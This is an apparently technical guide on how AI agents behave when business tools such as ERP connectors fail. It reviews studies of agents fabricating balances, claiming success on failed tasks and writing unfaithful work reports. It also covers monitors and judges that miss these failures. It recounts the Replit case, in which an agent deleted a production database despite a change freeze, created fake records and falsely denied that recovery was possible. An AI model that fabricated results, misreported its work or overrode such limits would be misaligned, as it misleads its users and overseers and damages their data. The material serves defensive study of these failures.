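In the first study, the tool cut the reply off before the requested value, so the agent could see that it had no balance to report. It answered dishonestly in 3.5% of cases. In the second, some rows were missing, but the agent could still calculate a plausible total from the others. It fabricated results in 38.3% of cases.

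A failed reply is therefore most dangerous when the part that arrives could be mistaken for an answer. This also fits the high rates for outdated, corrupted and redacted values in the first study, since each appears where the balance should be.

The studies' results for clearly marked errors also seem to conflict. In the first study's main test, agents were never dishonest after such an error, but in the second they fabricated data in 15.3% of runs after a denied permission and 13.2% after a request for authentication. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because Kaynar and colleagues counted any wrong figure as a fabrication, even when an agent had turned to another source and made an ordinary mistake there. The first study's tasks offered no other source.

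How often an agent fabricates data also depends on the model. In tests that varied only the reply, DeepSeek never fabricated data after an explicit refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B did in 33% of runs. When the reply contained partial data, even DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026), a larger benchmark, ran 15,456 cases on seven models and altered either the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output or the runtime environment. Here too, altered tool output was the main cause of lost performance.

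### Visible reasoning, honesty instructions and answer checks

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their experiment with several changes to the agent. The table shows how often agents fabricated:

| Version | All faults | Partial data |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Without written reasoning before each action | 25.6% | 52% |
| With an instruction never to fabricate | 13.7% | 40% |
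| With a monitor that checks the final answer by code only | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| With the full monitor, including a second model's check | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Written reasoning lets the model note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Without written reasoning, agents were correct just as often but fabricated more, under every fault and with every model.

The honesty instruction helped when the failure was visible to the agent. It reduced fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with missing rows, because an agent that hasn't detected the gap doesn't treat its total as invented.

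The monitor uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the agent's steps once an error has appeared. Before the answer goes out, it also does the following:

1. If the answer contains no value that code can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
2. If the answer is a sum, average or count, it recalculates the figure from the rows the tools returned and objects to a mismatch.
3. If none of the answer's main values appears in any tool output, it objects.
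4. If the answer passes, a second model checks whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

The agent may revise its answer once after an objection. Most of the checking is in code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, worked badly. Of that version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

These checks can catch an invented balance of 41,820 euros, because no tool returned that number, but not a total calculated from an incomplete list. If the agent receives three of the supplier's five open invoices and adds them correctly, the code will add the same three and get the same total. The supervising model doesn't help much either, because it responds to errors and a truncated list doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs with the full monitor.

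### Checking replies against invariants

The harness needs information beyond the reply itself to detect one that looks complete but is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, which sends extra queries and checks the results against invariants, meaning relations that must hold if the system works correctly.

For counts, it uses the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. If *N* is the number of invoices the ERP system reports for a filter, then

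*N*(supplier, open) + *N*(supplier, not open) = *N*(supplier).

Suppose the supplier has 300 invoices, of which five are open. A working system reports 5 open invoices and 295 that are not open, which add up to 300. If the system ignores the "open" condition, it reports 300 open invoices. It probably ignores "not open" too and reports another 300. The two counts then add up to 600 instead of 300, so the harness can detect that the first count is unreliable.

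This kind of fault occurs in real systems. Ten of 15 public research APIs ignored at least one plausible misspelling of a filter's name and returned a success status with the count for all records. One of these counts was 691 times too high. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page size returned fewer records than requested and did not report an error.

In the main benchmark, agents counted catalogue records while the server made such mistakes. An agent that passes on a wrong count hasn't fabricated it, since the tool did return that number, but the user is no better off. The table shows the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong count:

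| Model | No protection | Warning from the harness | Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | Harness withholds the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Most models reported the count even after being warned that it had failed a check. Allowing them to give no number made a large difference, much as the FAILED status did in Sethi and colleagues' study. But when the models received only a general caution, without the check's evidence, 73.3% of the open models' answers were wrong. A status line can therefore help only if the reply or the harness gives the model some sign of the failure.

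SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. On the open models, correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy without faults stayed at 84.9%. On six new fault types, a version that repaired counts automatically made 49 wrong repairs and marked them as verified.

The check misses faults that satisfy the invariant. On those same six types, the standard version still let through wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% without it. The count check also assumes that every invoice has a status and that nobody posts an invoice between the queries, so an accounts department would probably get false alarms at busy times.

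When agents had slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, rejecting any parameter missing from the API's published list reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. The whole of SilentGuard, which is much more complex, reduced them to 21.3%. A connector to an ERP system should run the parameter check first, because it needs no extra queries.

### A control total for a truncated invoice list

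Accountants have long used control totals to check that a batch of records is complete. The sending system calculates a total over the whole batch, and the receiving system recalculates it from the records that arrive. An agent's harness can do the same.

The supplier in the balance query has these open invoices:

| Invoice | Amount in euros |
|---|---|
| 6988 | 3,150 |
| 6994 | 8,900 |
| 7001 | 12,400 |
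| 7006 | 5,250 |
| 7013 | 4,100 |
| **Total** | **33,800** |

Suppose the connector returns only the first three rows and marks the reply as successful. The agent adds them up and gets 24,450 euros, which looks reasonable. If the database also sends the number and total of all matching invoices, the harness can compare them with what it received:

- **Row count:** 3 received, 5 expected.
- **Control total:** 3,150 + 8,900 + 12,400 = 24,450 received, 33,800 expected, so 9,350 euros are missing.

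The harness should then fetch the other two rows. If it can't, it should withhold the partial list and mark the reply as an error, with a message such as "Incomplete: 3 of 5 invoices received". Fetching the missing rows matters because withholding alone can also remove most of the correct lists. When SilentGuard applied its checks to lists under unfamiliar faults, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%.

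The control total also catches errors that leave the row count unchanged. If the connector dropped a zero from invoice 7001 and returned 1,240 euros, there would still be five rows, but they would add up to 22,640.

The check works only if the database calculates both figures before anything limits the number of rows. If the connector counts the rows it has received instead, a list cut to three rows will pass because the expected count will also be three. The list and the totals should reflect the same moment, or a new posting between the two queries will cause a false alarm. If the ERP system ignores the supplier filter in both queries, the figures will match for the wrong set of invoices, so the harness should also confirm that every row belongs to the right supplier.

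If the clerk wants only the balance, the connector should return the total calculated by the database, so the agent doesn't have to add up the invoices. The row-by-row check is for tasks in which the agent acts on each invoice, such as preparing payments.

### When the tool works

Agents seldom invent data when a tool returns a usable value. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 tasks that require a tool and in which the tool returns a different value from the one a model would probably remember. None of the 19 ranked models added invented details in more than 2.42% of these tasks.

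Skipping the tool was a more common mistake. Even the best model, Grok-4.3, made no valid call in 11.80% of the tasks and used the tool properly in 86.33%. Two weaker models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls. Some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible value. A harness can easily catch this by checking its own log for a call. It can also force a call whenever the clerk asks for a balance.

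Models ignored the returned value most often in finance, in a median of 12.24% of tasks, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. The true rates are probably lower, because the measure uses exact text matching, which sometimes rejects a correct paraphrase. Soni suggests that models use figures they remember, such as share prices, in place of the tool's result. This should be less of a problem for a supplier's balance, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

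### Broken tools in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of the model's safety tests, reports that GPT-5's reasoning version gave a deceptive answer in 11% of cases when its browsing tools were broken, compared with 61% for the earlier o3. When a question referred to an image that wasn't there, the rates were 9% and 87%. During training, OpenAI had disabled tools or made them return errors, and had rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete a task. The tests resembled this training, so the model may do worse with unfamiliar failures.

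Models' honesty about broken tools then barely improved. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), every browsing call returned an error, and GPT-5.2 answered deceptively in 9.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.1. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty after marked errors with a weaker model, probably because the questions were different. A model can often answer a question about the web from memory and claim it looked the answer up, but it can't recall the balance of a fictional account.

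The same card shows how an output format can cause fabrication. GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images in 88.8% of cases when the prompt had strict format requirements, and in 54% when it didn't. For GPT-5.1, both rates were about 34%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no way to report a failure. A harness that requires the agent to return a balance as a number creates the same problem, so its output format needs a status field next to the balance.

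Later system cards add less about failed tools. For its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in past conversations and estimated how often it was deceptive. The estimate covers ordinary use, where broken tools may be uncommon.

Anthropic has tested a related case, in which the model has no tool at all. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used 500 prompts that required unavailable tools, such as database queries, and 500 with missing attachments or other inputs. The summary gives the model a score of 84.8% for avoiding hallucination.

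Training has clearly reduced fabrication after visible errors, at least in OpenAI's models. It has helped much less with errors the model can't see, as the GPT-5.6 results with wrong counts show. These figures don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would respond to a broken tool. Even a perfectly honest model can't report a missing invoice if nothing in the reply indicates the invoice exists.

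### Choosing a defence for each fault

The connector is the best place to start because it can mark an unsignalled failure as an error before the model receives the reply. Sethi and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, where fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0% when an explicit refusal replaced partial data.

| Fault | Main defence |
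|---|---|
| Timeout, server error or refused access | Pass the error to the model as an error, never as an empty result |
| Corrupted, redacted or missing value | Have the connector check that the value is present and is a number, and mark the reply as failed if not. Require a status line in case the connector misses something |
| Outdated value | Attach the time of the last update, and reject data older than a set limit |
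| Nothing found | Return "search completed, 0 records", and use a different reply for a failed search |
| Missing rows | Send a row count and control total from the database, and fetch the rest |
| Ignored filter | Reject unknown parameters, check the returned rows, and use a count invariant for important figures |
| Value that no tool returned | Compare every figure in the answer with the tool replies |
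| Wrong total from complete data | Recalculate it in code |

An instruction to be honest is worth adding to all of these, since it takes little effort and helps with visible errors. For a single figure such as a balance, the harness can also stop the model from writing the number. The model writes "The balance is" followed by a placeholder, and the harness inserts the value from the tool's reply if it has passed the connector's checks. If there is no valid value, the harness sends the clerk a fixed failure message.

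## Reports of success that the records contradict

A harness can compare each figure in an agent's answer with the tools' replies, but that doesn't show whether the agent finished the task. In a false success, the agent reports a task as completed when the records show otherwise. Unlike fabrication, this requires neither an invented value nor a faulty reply. Every call may have returned correctly while the required change is missing, wrong or accompanied by unwanted changes:

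- The agent saves invoice 7001 as a draft and the ERP system confirms the save, but the ledger still shows no debt.
- The agent posts the invoice to the wrong company in the group, and the system confirms the posting.
- The agent posts the invoice correctly, but an automatic rule then blocks the payment.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between successful calls and completed tasks. It tested eight model configurations on 206 email and calendar tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, of which 99.7% returned without a failure, but it passed only 33.5% of the tasks. Some tasks failed because they needed tools that the agents didn't have, but excluding tasks with known access problems lowered the pass rate to 28.3%.

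### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied what agents report when they fail, using published runs from two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The benchmark compares the final state of the data with the expected state, so it can identify failures regardless of what the agent wrote. Advani labelled the failed runs by searching their closing messages for words that claim success, such as "successfully", or admit failure, such as "unable". A manual check of 200 runs agreed with these labels in 91.5% of cases.

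The second benchmark was AppWorld, the simulated set of apps mentioned earlier. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, and automatic tests check the apps' data. The agent's report can therefore be compared with the test results without interpreting its language.

| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
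| tau2-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These figures are shares of failures, not of all tasks. The 616 false successes in tau2-bench were about 6% of its 9,876 runs. The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It covers only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished.

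The eight models in tau2-bench differed widely in how often they claimed success when they had failed. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures, the two Claude models in roughly a third, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen is a reasoning model, but it tended to use its written reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently and so expose false claims early. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting where the customer could do this and it had just 15 false successes.

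In AppWorld, agents that falsely reported success had typically made only a series of reads before claiming completion. A harness can catch this without a model, and should reject the claim if the task requires a change and the action ledger contains no confirmed write.

### Why language-model judges miss false successes

Many companies use a second model to judge from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with several prompts and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

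No judge scored above 0.64 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing statements as evidence that the task was complete. When Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64, the best result. When the judges rated only failed runs, they consistently found honest failures more suspicious than false successes. A company that used such a judge to reward agents would therefore favour agents that hide their failures.

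Simple trained classifiers did better. They learn which patterns accompany false success from counts of words and word pairs in a transcript or, in AppWorld, from the sequence of calls. On tasks outside their training data, they scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench and up to 0.95 on AppWorld. One classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Advani also reports that if staff review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison understates the judge's relative performance, because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. With 95 false successes in 200 runs, even a perfect judge could find only 21% of them in the 20 runs reviewed. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and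 the classifier's is still clearly higher.

The classifier can help staff choose which reports to review, but it can't replace checking the records. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. A version trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Writing style also affects the verdicts. When Advani rewrote honest failures in confident language, classifiers and judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

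### Unfaithful work reports by coding agents

A report can also mislead when the task succeeded. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own work. They first classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected:

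| Category | Claims | What it could look like in an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "I posted 14 invoices", when the list shows ten |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A confirmation for another supplier's invoice 7001 |
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "The supplier will get the money tonight", when the agent has only posted the invoice |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | "The bank rejected the payment", when nobody has established the cause |

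The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, had tested the previous version of the software.

Yang and colleagues then took a separate random sample of 435 reports to measure how common the problem is. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. In the challenged cases, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

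GPT-6 Astra judged reports well when the researchers' detector had it split each report into claims and compare each claim with the record of the work. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

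This qualifies Advani's result, which came from older judges that gave one verdict on a whole run, although the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues' reference labels came from the same work records that the detector read. A detector of this kind can't find a back-end change that never appears in those records.

### Changes that start after the write

Business systems often make further changes automatically after a write. A database trigger is code that runs when a row changes, and a workflow is a longer automatic process that may update many tables. The tool's reply usually covers only the change the agent requested.

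Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested this on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and technical incidents. The researchers work at Skyfall AI, not at ServiceNow. Their system had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee:

1. The employee now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers the employee's security clearance by one level.
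2. The lower clearance starts a second workflow, which takes away any item that requires a higher level.
3. The agent has received two success replies, although the employee may no longer have the equipment.

Four models each attempted 50 tasks twice, once with ordinary tool replies and once with an added log of every database change. The table shows how often they reached the goal and how often they did so without breaking a constraint.

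| Model | Tool replies: goal reached | Tool replies: no constraint broken | With change log: goal reached | With change log: no constraint broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With only 50 tasks, 2% is a single success, but all four models improved with the log. They still failed most tasks, so seeing the changes was not enough. The logs are also long, and one update in a sample log produced 88 recorded changes in four tables. Claude Sonnet's average cost per task doubled, from $1.79 to $3.60. Newer models may interpret such logs better, but they would still need access to them.

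### Comparing approved changes with actual changes

A program can make this comparison instead of the model. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime called EffectMatch. In the paper's example, the company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", but a trigger also inserts an unapproved notification. A read-back of the invoice would show "paid" but not the notification.

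Let *A* be the list of approved changes and *E* the list of changes that the operation made. EffectMatch gives one of three verdicts:

- **Exact:** *E* is complete, and *E* = *A*.
- **Diverged:** *E* is complete, and *E* ≠ *A*.
- **Indeterminate:** the runtime can't establish that *E* is complete.

In a suitable database, it works as follows:

1. The application, not the agent, supplies *A* before the operation starts.
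2. The runtime carries out the operation in a transaction and holds the transaction open.
3. Recording triggers on every covered table list all the writes, including those that other triggers cause.
4. The runtime commits only if the verdict is exact. Otherwise it rolls everything back.
5. It saves its decision, and later steps may start only after an exact result.

In tests of EffectMatch on three database tasks, triggers added a write, removed a row or altered a value. A rule that checked the SQL statements accepted all 27 wrong results because the statements hadn't changed, while EffectMatch rejected them all. In 12 business tasks, a simpler safeguard that discarded work after a tool error accepted all 117 wrong results, and EffectMatch accepted none. EffectMatch and the simpler safeguard both committed every run that had no injected fault, but the simpler safeguard blocked 12 runs in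 which a repeated call had left the result correct, all of which EffectMatch committed.

A check that is given the right answer should do this well, so the perfect scores mainly show that the mechanism works. Writing *A* for each kind of task is harder. If a company leaves a legitimate side effect, such as a routine log entry, out of *A*, the check will block correct work.

EffectMatch also locks the covered tables until the transaction ends, which could delay other clerks in a busy ledger. In a test, its extra safety checks raised the typical time for a small database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. If a remote service can't keep a change pending, the runtime can only compare the results afterwards and stop the next step. This will often be the case for an ERP system reached through an ordinary API.

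### A report on invoice 7001 that the clerk can trust

A company can use the same comparison after the write, even without a special runtime. The harness should do the checking in code:

1. **State the required end condition before acting.** There must be exactly one posting of invoice 7001 for this supplier, in the right company, for 12,400 euros and with no payment block. The harness should derive this from the clerk's instruction and the company's rules. If the agent wrote the condition, a misread amount could appear in both the posting and the test.
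2. **Record the starting point.** The supplier has four open invoices worth 21,400 euros, so the balance should rise to 33,800.
3. **Read the result from the system of record with a separate query.** The harness waits until any processing delay has passed and searches the ledger itself, not a reporting copy. It searches by supplier and invoice number, because a search for the returned document number would miss a second posting.
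4. **List unexpected changes.** The harness compares the records with the starting point and reads the change log, if the system has one.
5. **Attach the document numbers and the time of the query,** so that the clerk can check the result.
6. **Name what is unknown.** This includes anything the harness couldn't read and anything that depends on a later event.

Suppose the company has a workflow that blocks payment of any invoice above 10,000 euros until a manager approves it. The agent posts invoice 7001 at 16:00 and receives a success reply. The harness then finds the following:

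| Check | Required | Found at 16:04 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings of this invoice | One | One, document 1900004512 | Met |
| Company | As instructed | The same | Met |
| Amount | 12,400 euros | 12,400 euros | Met |
| Supplier's balance | 33,800 euros | 33,800 euros | Met |
| Payment block | None | Set by the approval workflow | Not met |
| Other changes | None | An approval request to a manager | Unexpected |

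"Invoice 7001 is posted and will be paid tonight" would be a false report of success if the payment still needed a manager's approval, even though the posting is correct. A trustworthy report would read: "Invoice 7001 is in the ledger as document 1900004512, for 12,400 euros. A workflow has blocked the payment and sent a manager an approval request. Tonight's payment job will skip the invoice unless the manager approves it before 22:00. I don't know whether the manager has seen the request."

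The harness should let the agent report the task as complete only if every check passes. This would catch many of the duplicates in Li's Limbo study, where agents reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. If the agent had posted the invoice again as "7001-A", the search by number would not find it, but the balance check would catch it because the balance would be 46,200 euros.

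The balance can also differ for a harmless reason, such as a colleague posting another invoice in the meantime. The harness should then list the extra document and who posted it. If the system doesn't record who made a change, the report should state that the cause is unknown.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the production database after nine days. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. But the agent still had access to the live data, because Replit used one database for development and the live app.

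OODA Loop's *AI coding assistant lies, invents 4,000 fake users* reports that the agent also created 4,000 fictional user records and that Lemkin said it had lied about unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and "panicked" after its queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). As in the PocketOS case, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. But SaaStr's account also mentions the empty queries, which suggests that the agent may have treated missing data as a reason to act.

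The agent also wrongly ruled out recovery. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and, by SaaStr's account, claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but Lemkin recovered the data. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have presented a guess as fact. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing more about AI's false statements, he "would have challenged that".

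Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and said that Replit had started to separate development and production databases automatically. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. According to SaaStr, Replit improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode for planning without making changes. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

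According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database. It reads a copy that may lag slightly, so its answers about live data can miss very recent changes. Its changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit asks the user to approve them first.

Replit explains that rollbacks now leave the database unchanged by default and that restoring production data is a separate procedure. A user who sees that a rollback succeeded therefore still has to check whether the data have been restored.

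## Testing an agent before it may write to live systems

Replit separated its development and production databases only after an agent had deleted live data. A company can separate them before its agent posts its first invoice, then test the agent by deliberately causing faults in the development copy. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use.

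### Building the test

For invoice 7001, the test needs five things:

1. **A copy of the ERP system that software can reset.** It should have the company's real settings, such as the duplicate-invoice check and the approval workflows, but invented suppliers and a dummy bank. The model, instructions, harness and connector should be the ones planned for live use. Without a reset after each run, an invoice left over from one run would look like a duplicate in the next.
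2. **A hidden record of effects.** This lists every committed change, including changes that the agent later reverses. The agent can't read it.
3. **A fault at a known point.** In his Limbo study, Li tied each fault to a particular call, such as the first attempt to charge a certain customer, so every model faced the same fault at the same moment.
4. **A matching run without the fault.** This shows whether the agent can do the task at all.
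5. **A pause before scoring.** Requests still in a queue have to finish first, because one of them may create a duplicate after the agent's last message.

Companies usually can't test an agent on customers' real data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) instead generates a complete fictional company, with consistent records across its sales, support and messaging systems, and calculates the correct answers from those records.

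The point of the fault determines the right response, even when the agent receives the same message:

| What the test does | What the agent receives | What the ledger holds | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the request on its way to the ERP system | Timeout | No invoice | Establish that nothing is pending, then post once |
| Drops the reply after the commit | Timeout | One invoice | Find it and report its document number |
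| Holds the request for 90 seconds | Timeout | Nothing, then one invoice | Repeat with the same key, or hand over |
| Delivers the request twice | Success | Two invoices, unless a key prevents it | Send a key with the first attempt |
| Suppresses the change | Success | No invoice | Read back and report that the posting is missing |

The test software should log each stage of a request separately. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) distinguishes accepting the request, starting work, committing the change, generating the reply and dropping the reply. The tester can then use the log to confirm that the fault occurred after the commit.

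The test software can also be wrong. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, because its grader accepted empty responses. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) therefore treats the test harness as software that needs its own tests, including cases with known answers. Three scripted agents are a good start. One that does nothing should score zero, one that follows a known solution should get full marks, and one that always resends its requests should create a duplicate in exactly the cases where the first request took effect.

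### Scoring each kind of result separately

A single pass rate would treat an agent that honestly reports a failure the same as one that pays a supplier twice. The test should give each run several scores:

| Score | What counts for invoice 7001 |
|---|---|
| Correct result | Exactly one correct posting, no other changes, and a true report |
| Honest failure | The agent didn't finish, or doesn't know whether it did, and reports that |
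| Fabrication | The agent states a value, such as a document number, that no tool reply supports |
| False success | The agent reports completion, but the posting is missing or wrong |
| Duplicate | The hidden record has two postings, even if the agent reversed one |
| Collateral change | The agent changed a record that the task did not concern |

One run can count under several headings. Testers also need to separate honest failures on tasks that the fault made impossible from honest failures on tasks that the agent could have finished. Otherwise, an agent that always gives up would look perfectly safe.

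Checking the final state of the database is not enough to find duplicates. Zhu and colleagues note that it can look correct and still hide an extra, irreversible action. *RetryBench* (2026) penalises an unjustified retry even if no duplicate results. That seems right for payments, because an agent that resends a payment without checking whether the first one went through avoids a duplicate only by luck.

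It also helps to record when the agent saw evidence of the fault. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,191 runs with injected faults, including writes that the tool reported as successful but never made. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27. If the agent didn't look in time, the harness can do the read-back itself. If the agent saw the evidence and ignored it, the company needs a better model or a check in code.

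A test that checks only an agent's messages and calls can miss errors in the system's records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent charged a customer 15.50 dollars twice. The agent passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order. Only the check of the records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The other benchmark, Thinkingbox, comes largely from Microsoft and contains 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*). In each workflow, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in an isolated session. Hidden checks then compare the final database with the required one. Across 12 models, 79,853 runs failed these checks. In 81% of the failed runs, the agent had made at least one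 write and ended the conversation normally, and in 67% the last tool reply also contained no error. In 43% of the failed runs, the checks found a change that the task did not call for.

### Passing once and passing every time

Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every workflow, which gives two measures. If a model passes workflow *i* in *cᵢ* of its 20 runs, then

- the single-run rate is the average of *cᵢ* / 20 over all workflows
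- the all-runs rate is the share of workflows with *cᵢ* = 20.

Claude Opus 5 had the best result on both, with 66.50% on a single run and 47.53% in all 20. If every workflow had the same 66.5% chance of success, the all-runs rate would be

0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%, which is less than one workflow in 507. The actual number was 241. Failures are therefore concentrated in certain workflows, and models differ greatly in how concentrated they are:

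| Model | Single-run rate | Workflows passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look nearly equal on a single run, but a company could do much more with Astra because it could give Astra the kinds of work it always completes and send the rest to people. Kimi completed 94% of the workflows at least once, but that doesn't help with invoices because a company can't post the same invoice 20 times and keep the best attempt.

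(The percentages that Li and colleagues publish for all 20 runs are slightly higher than these counts for most models. Their formula gives partial credit for near misses, so a workflow passed 19 times counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a pass.)

Thinkingbox mainly tests whether the agent leaves the records correct. In 477 of its 507 workflows, the checks don't cover the agent's final message, so an agent that makes the right change and then gives the user a false account of it still passes. The simulated user, played by GPT-5.4 mini, also adds some noise to the results. Two other models flagged 6.3% of its replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they sampled. In conversations with GPT-5.2, the flagged share was 24%, so the simulated user's errors may explain part of that model's poor result.

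Banerjee and colleagues, using fewer runs, also found that failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Their best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds and passed 78.2% of tasks in all three. If every task had been equally likely to pass, about 63% would have passed in all three rounds.

The closest evidence for the newest models comes from general questions rather than transactions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try, and 92.4% when it had to be right on all four tries at each of four close variants of a question. At a low setting, it scored 94.9% and 74.3% on these measures. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting scored 93.4% and 73.7%. Nobody has published Thinkingbox results for either model, but these figures suggest that a company's own test should reword each instruction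 several ways, as different clerks would, and use the same reasoning setting as the live agent.

### What ReliabilityBench, ERP-Bench and CRM-Agent-Bench cover

None of these three published benchmarks tests what happens when a write succeeds but its reply is lost, so a company that saves work by relying on them alone would leave that case untested.

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2025) comes closest to this kind of test in its aim. He tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with 1,280 runs in total. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when he reworded the instructions and added distracting details, and to 84.0% when he also injected faults. When he tested each fault type separately, agents did best with timeouts, succeeding in 79 of 80 runs (98.75%), and worst with rate limits, succeeding in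 75 of 80 (93.75%). The ranking is uncertain because the best and worst results differ by only four runs.

The good result for timeouts is also weak evidence that an agent would handle them safely in live use. When Gupta's software injects a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so resending is always safe. In a live system, a request can time out after it has been processed. An agent that resent every timed-out invoice without checking would do well in this test but could pay suppliers twice in live use.

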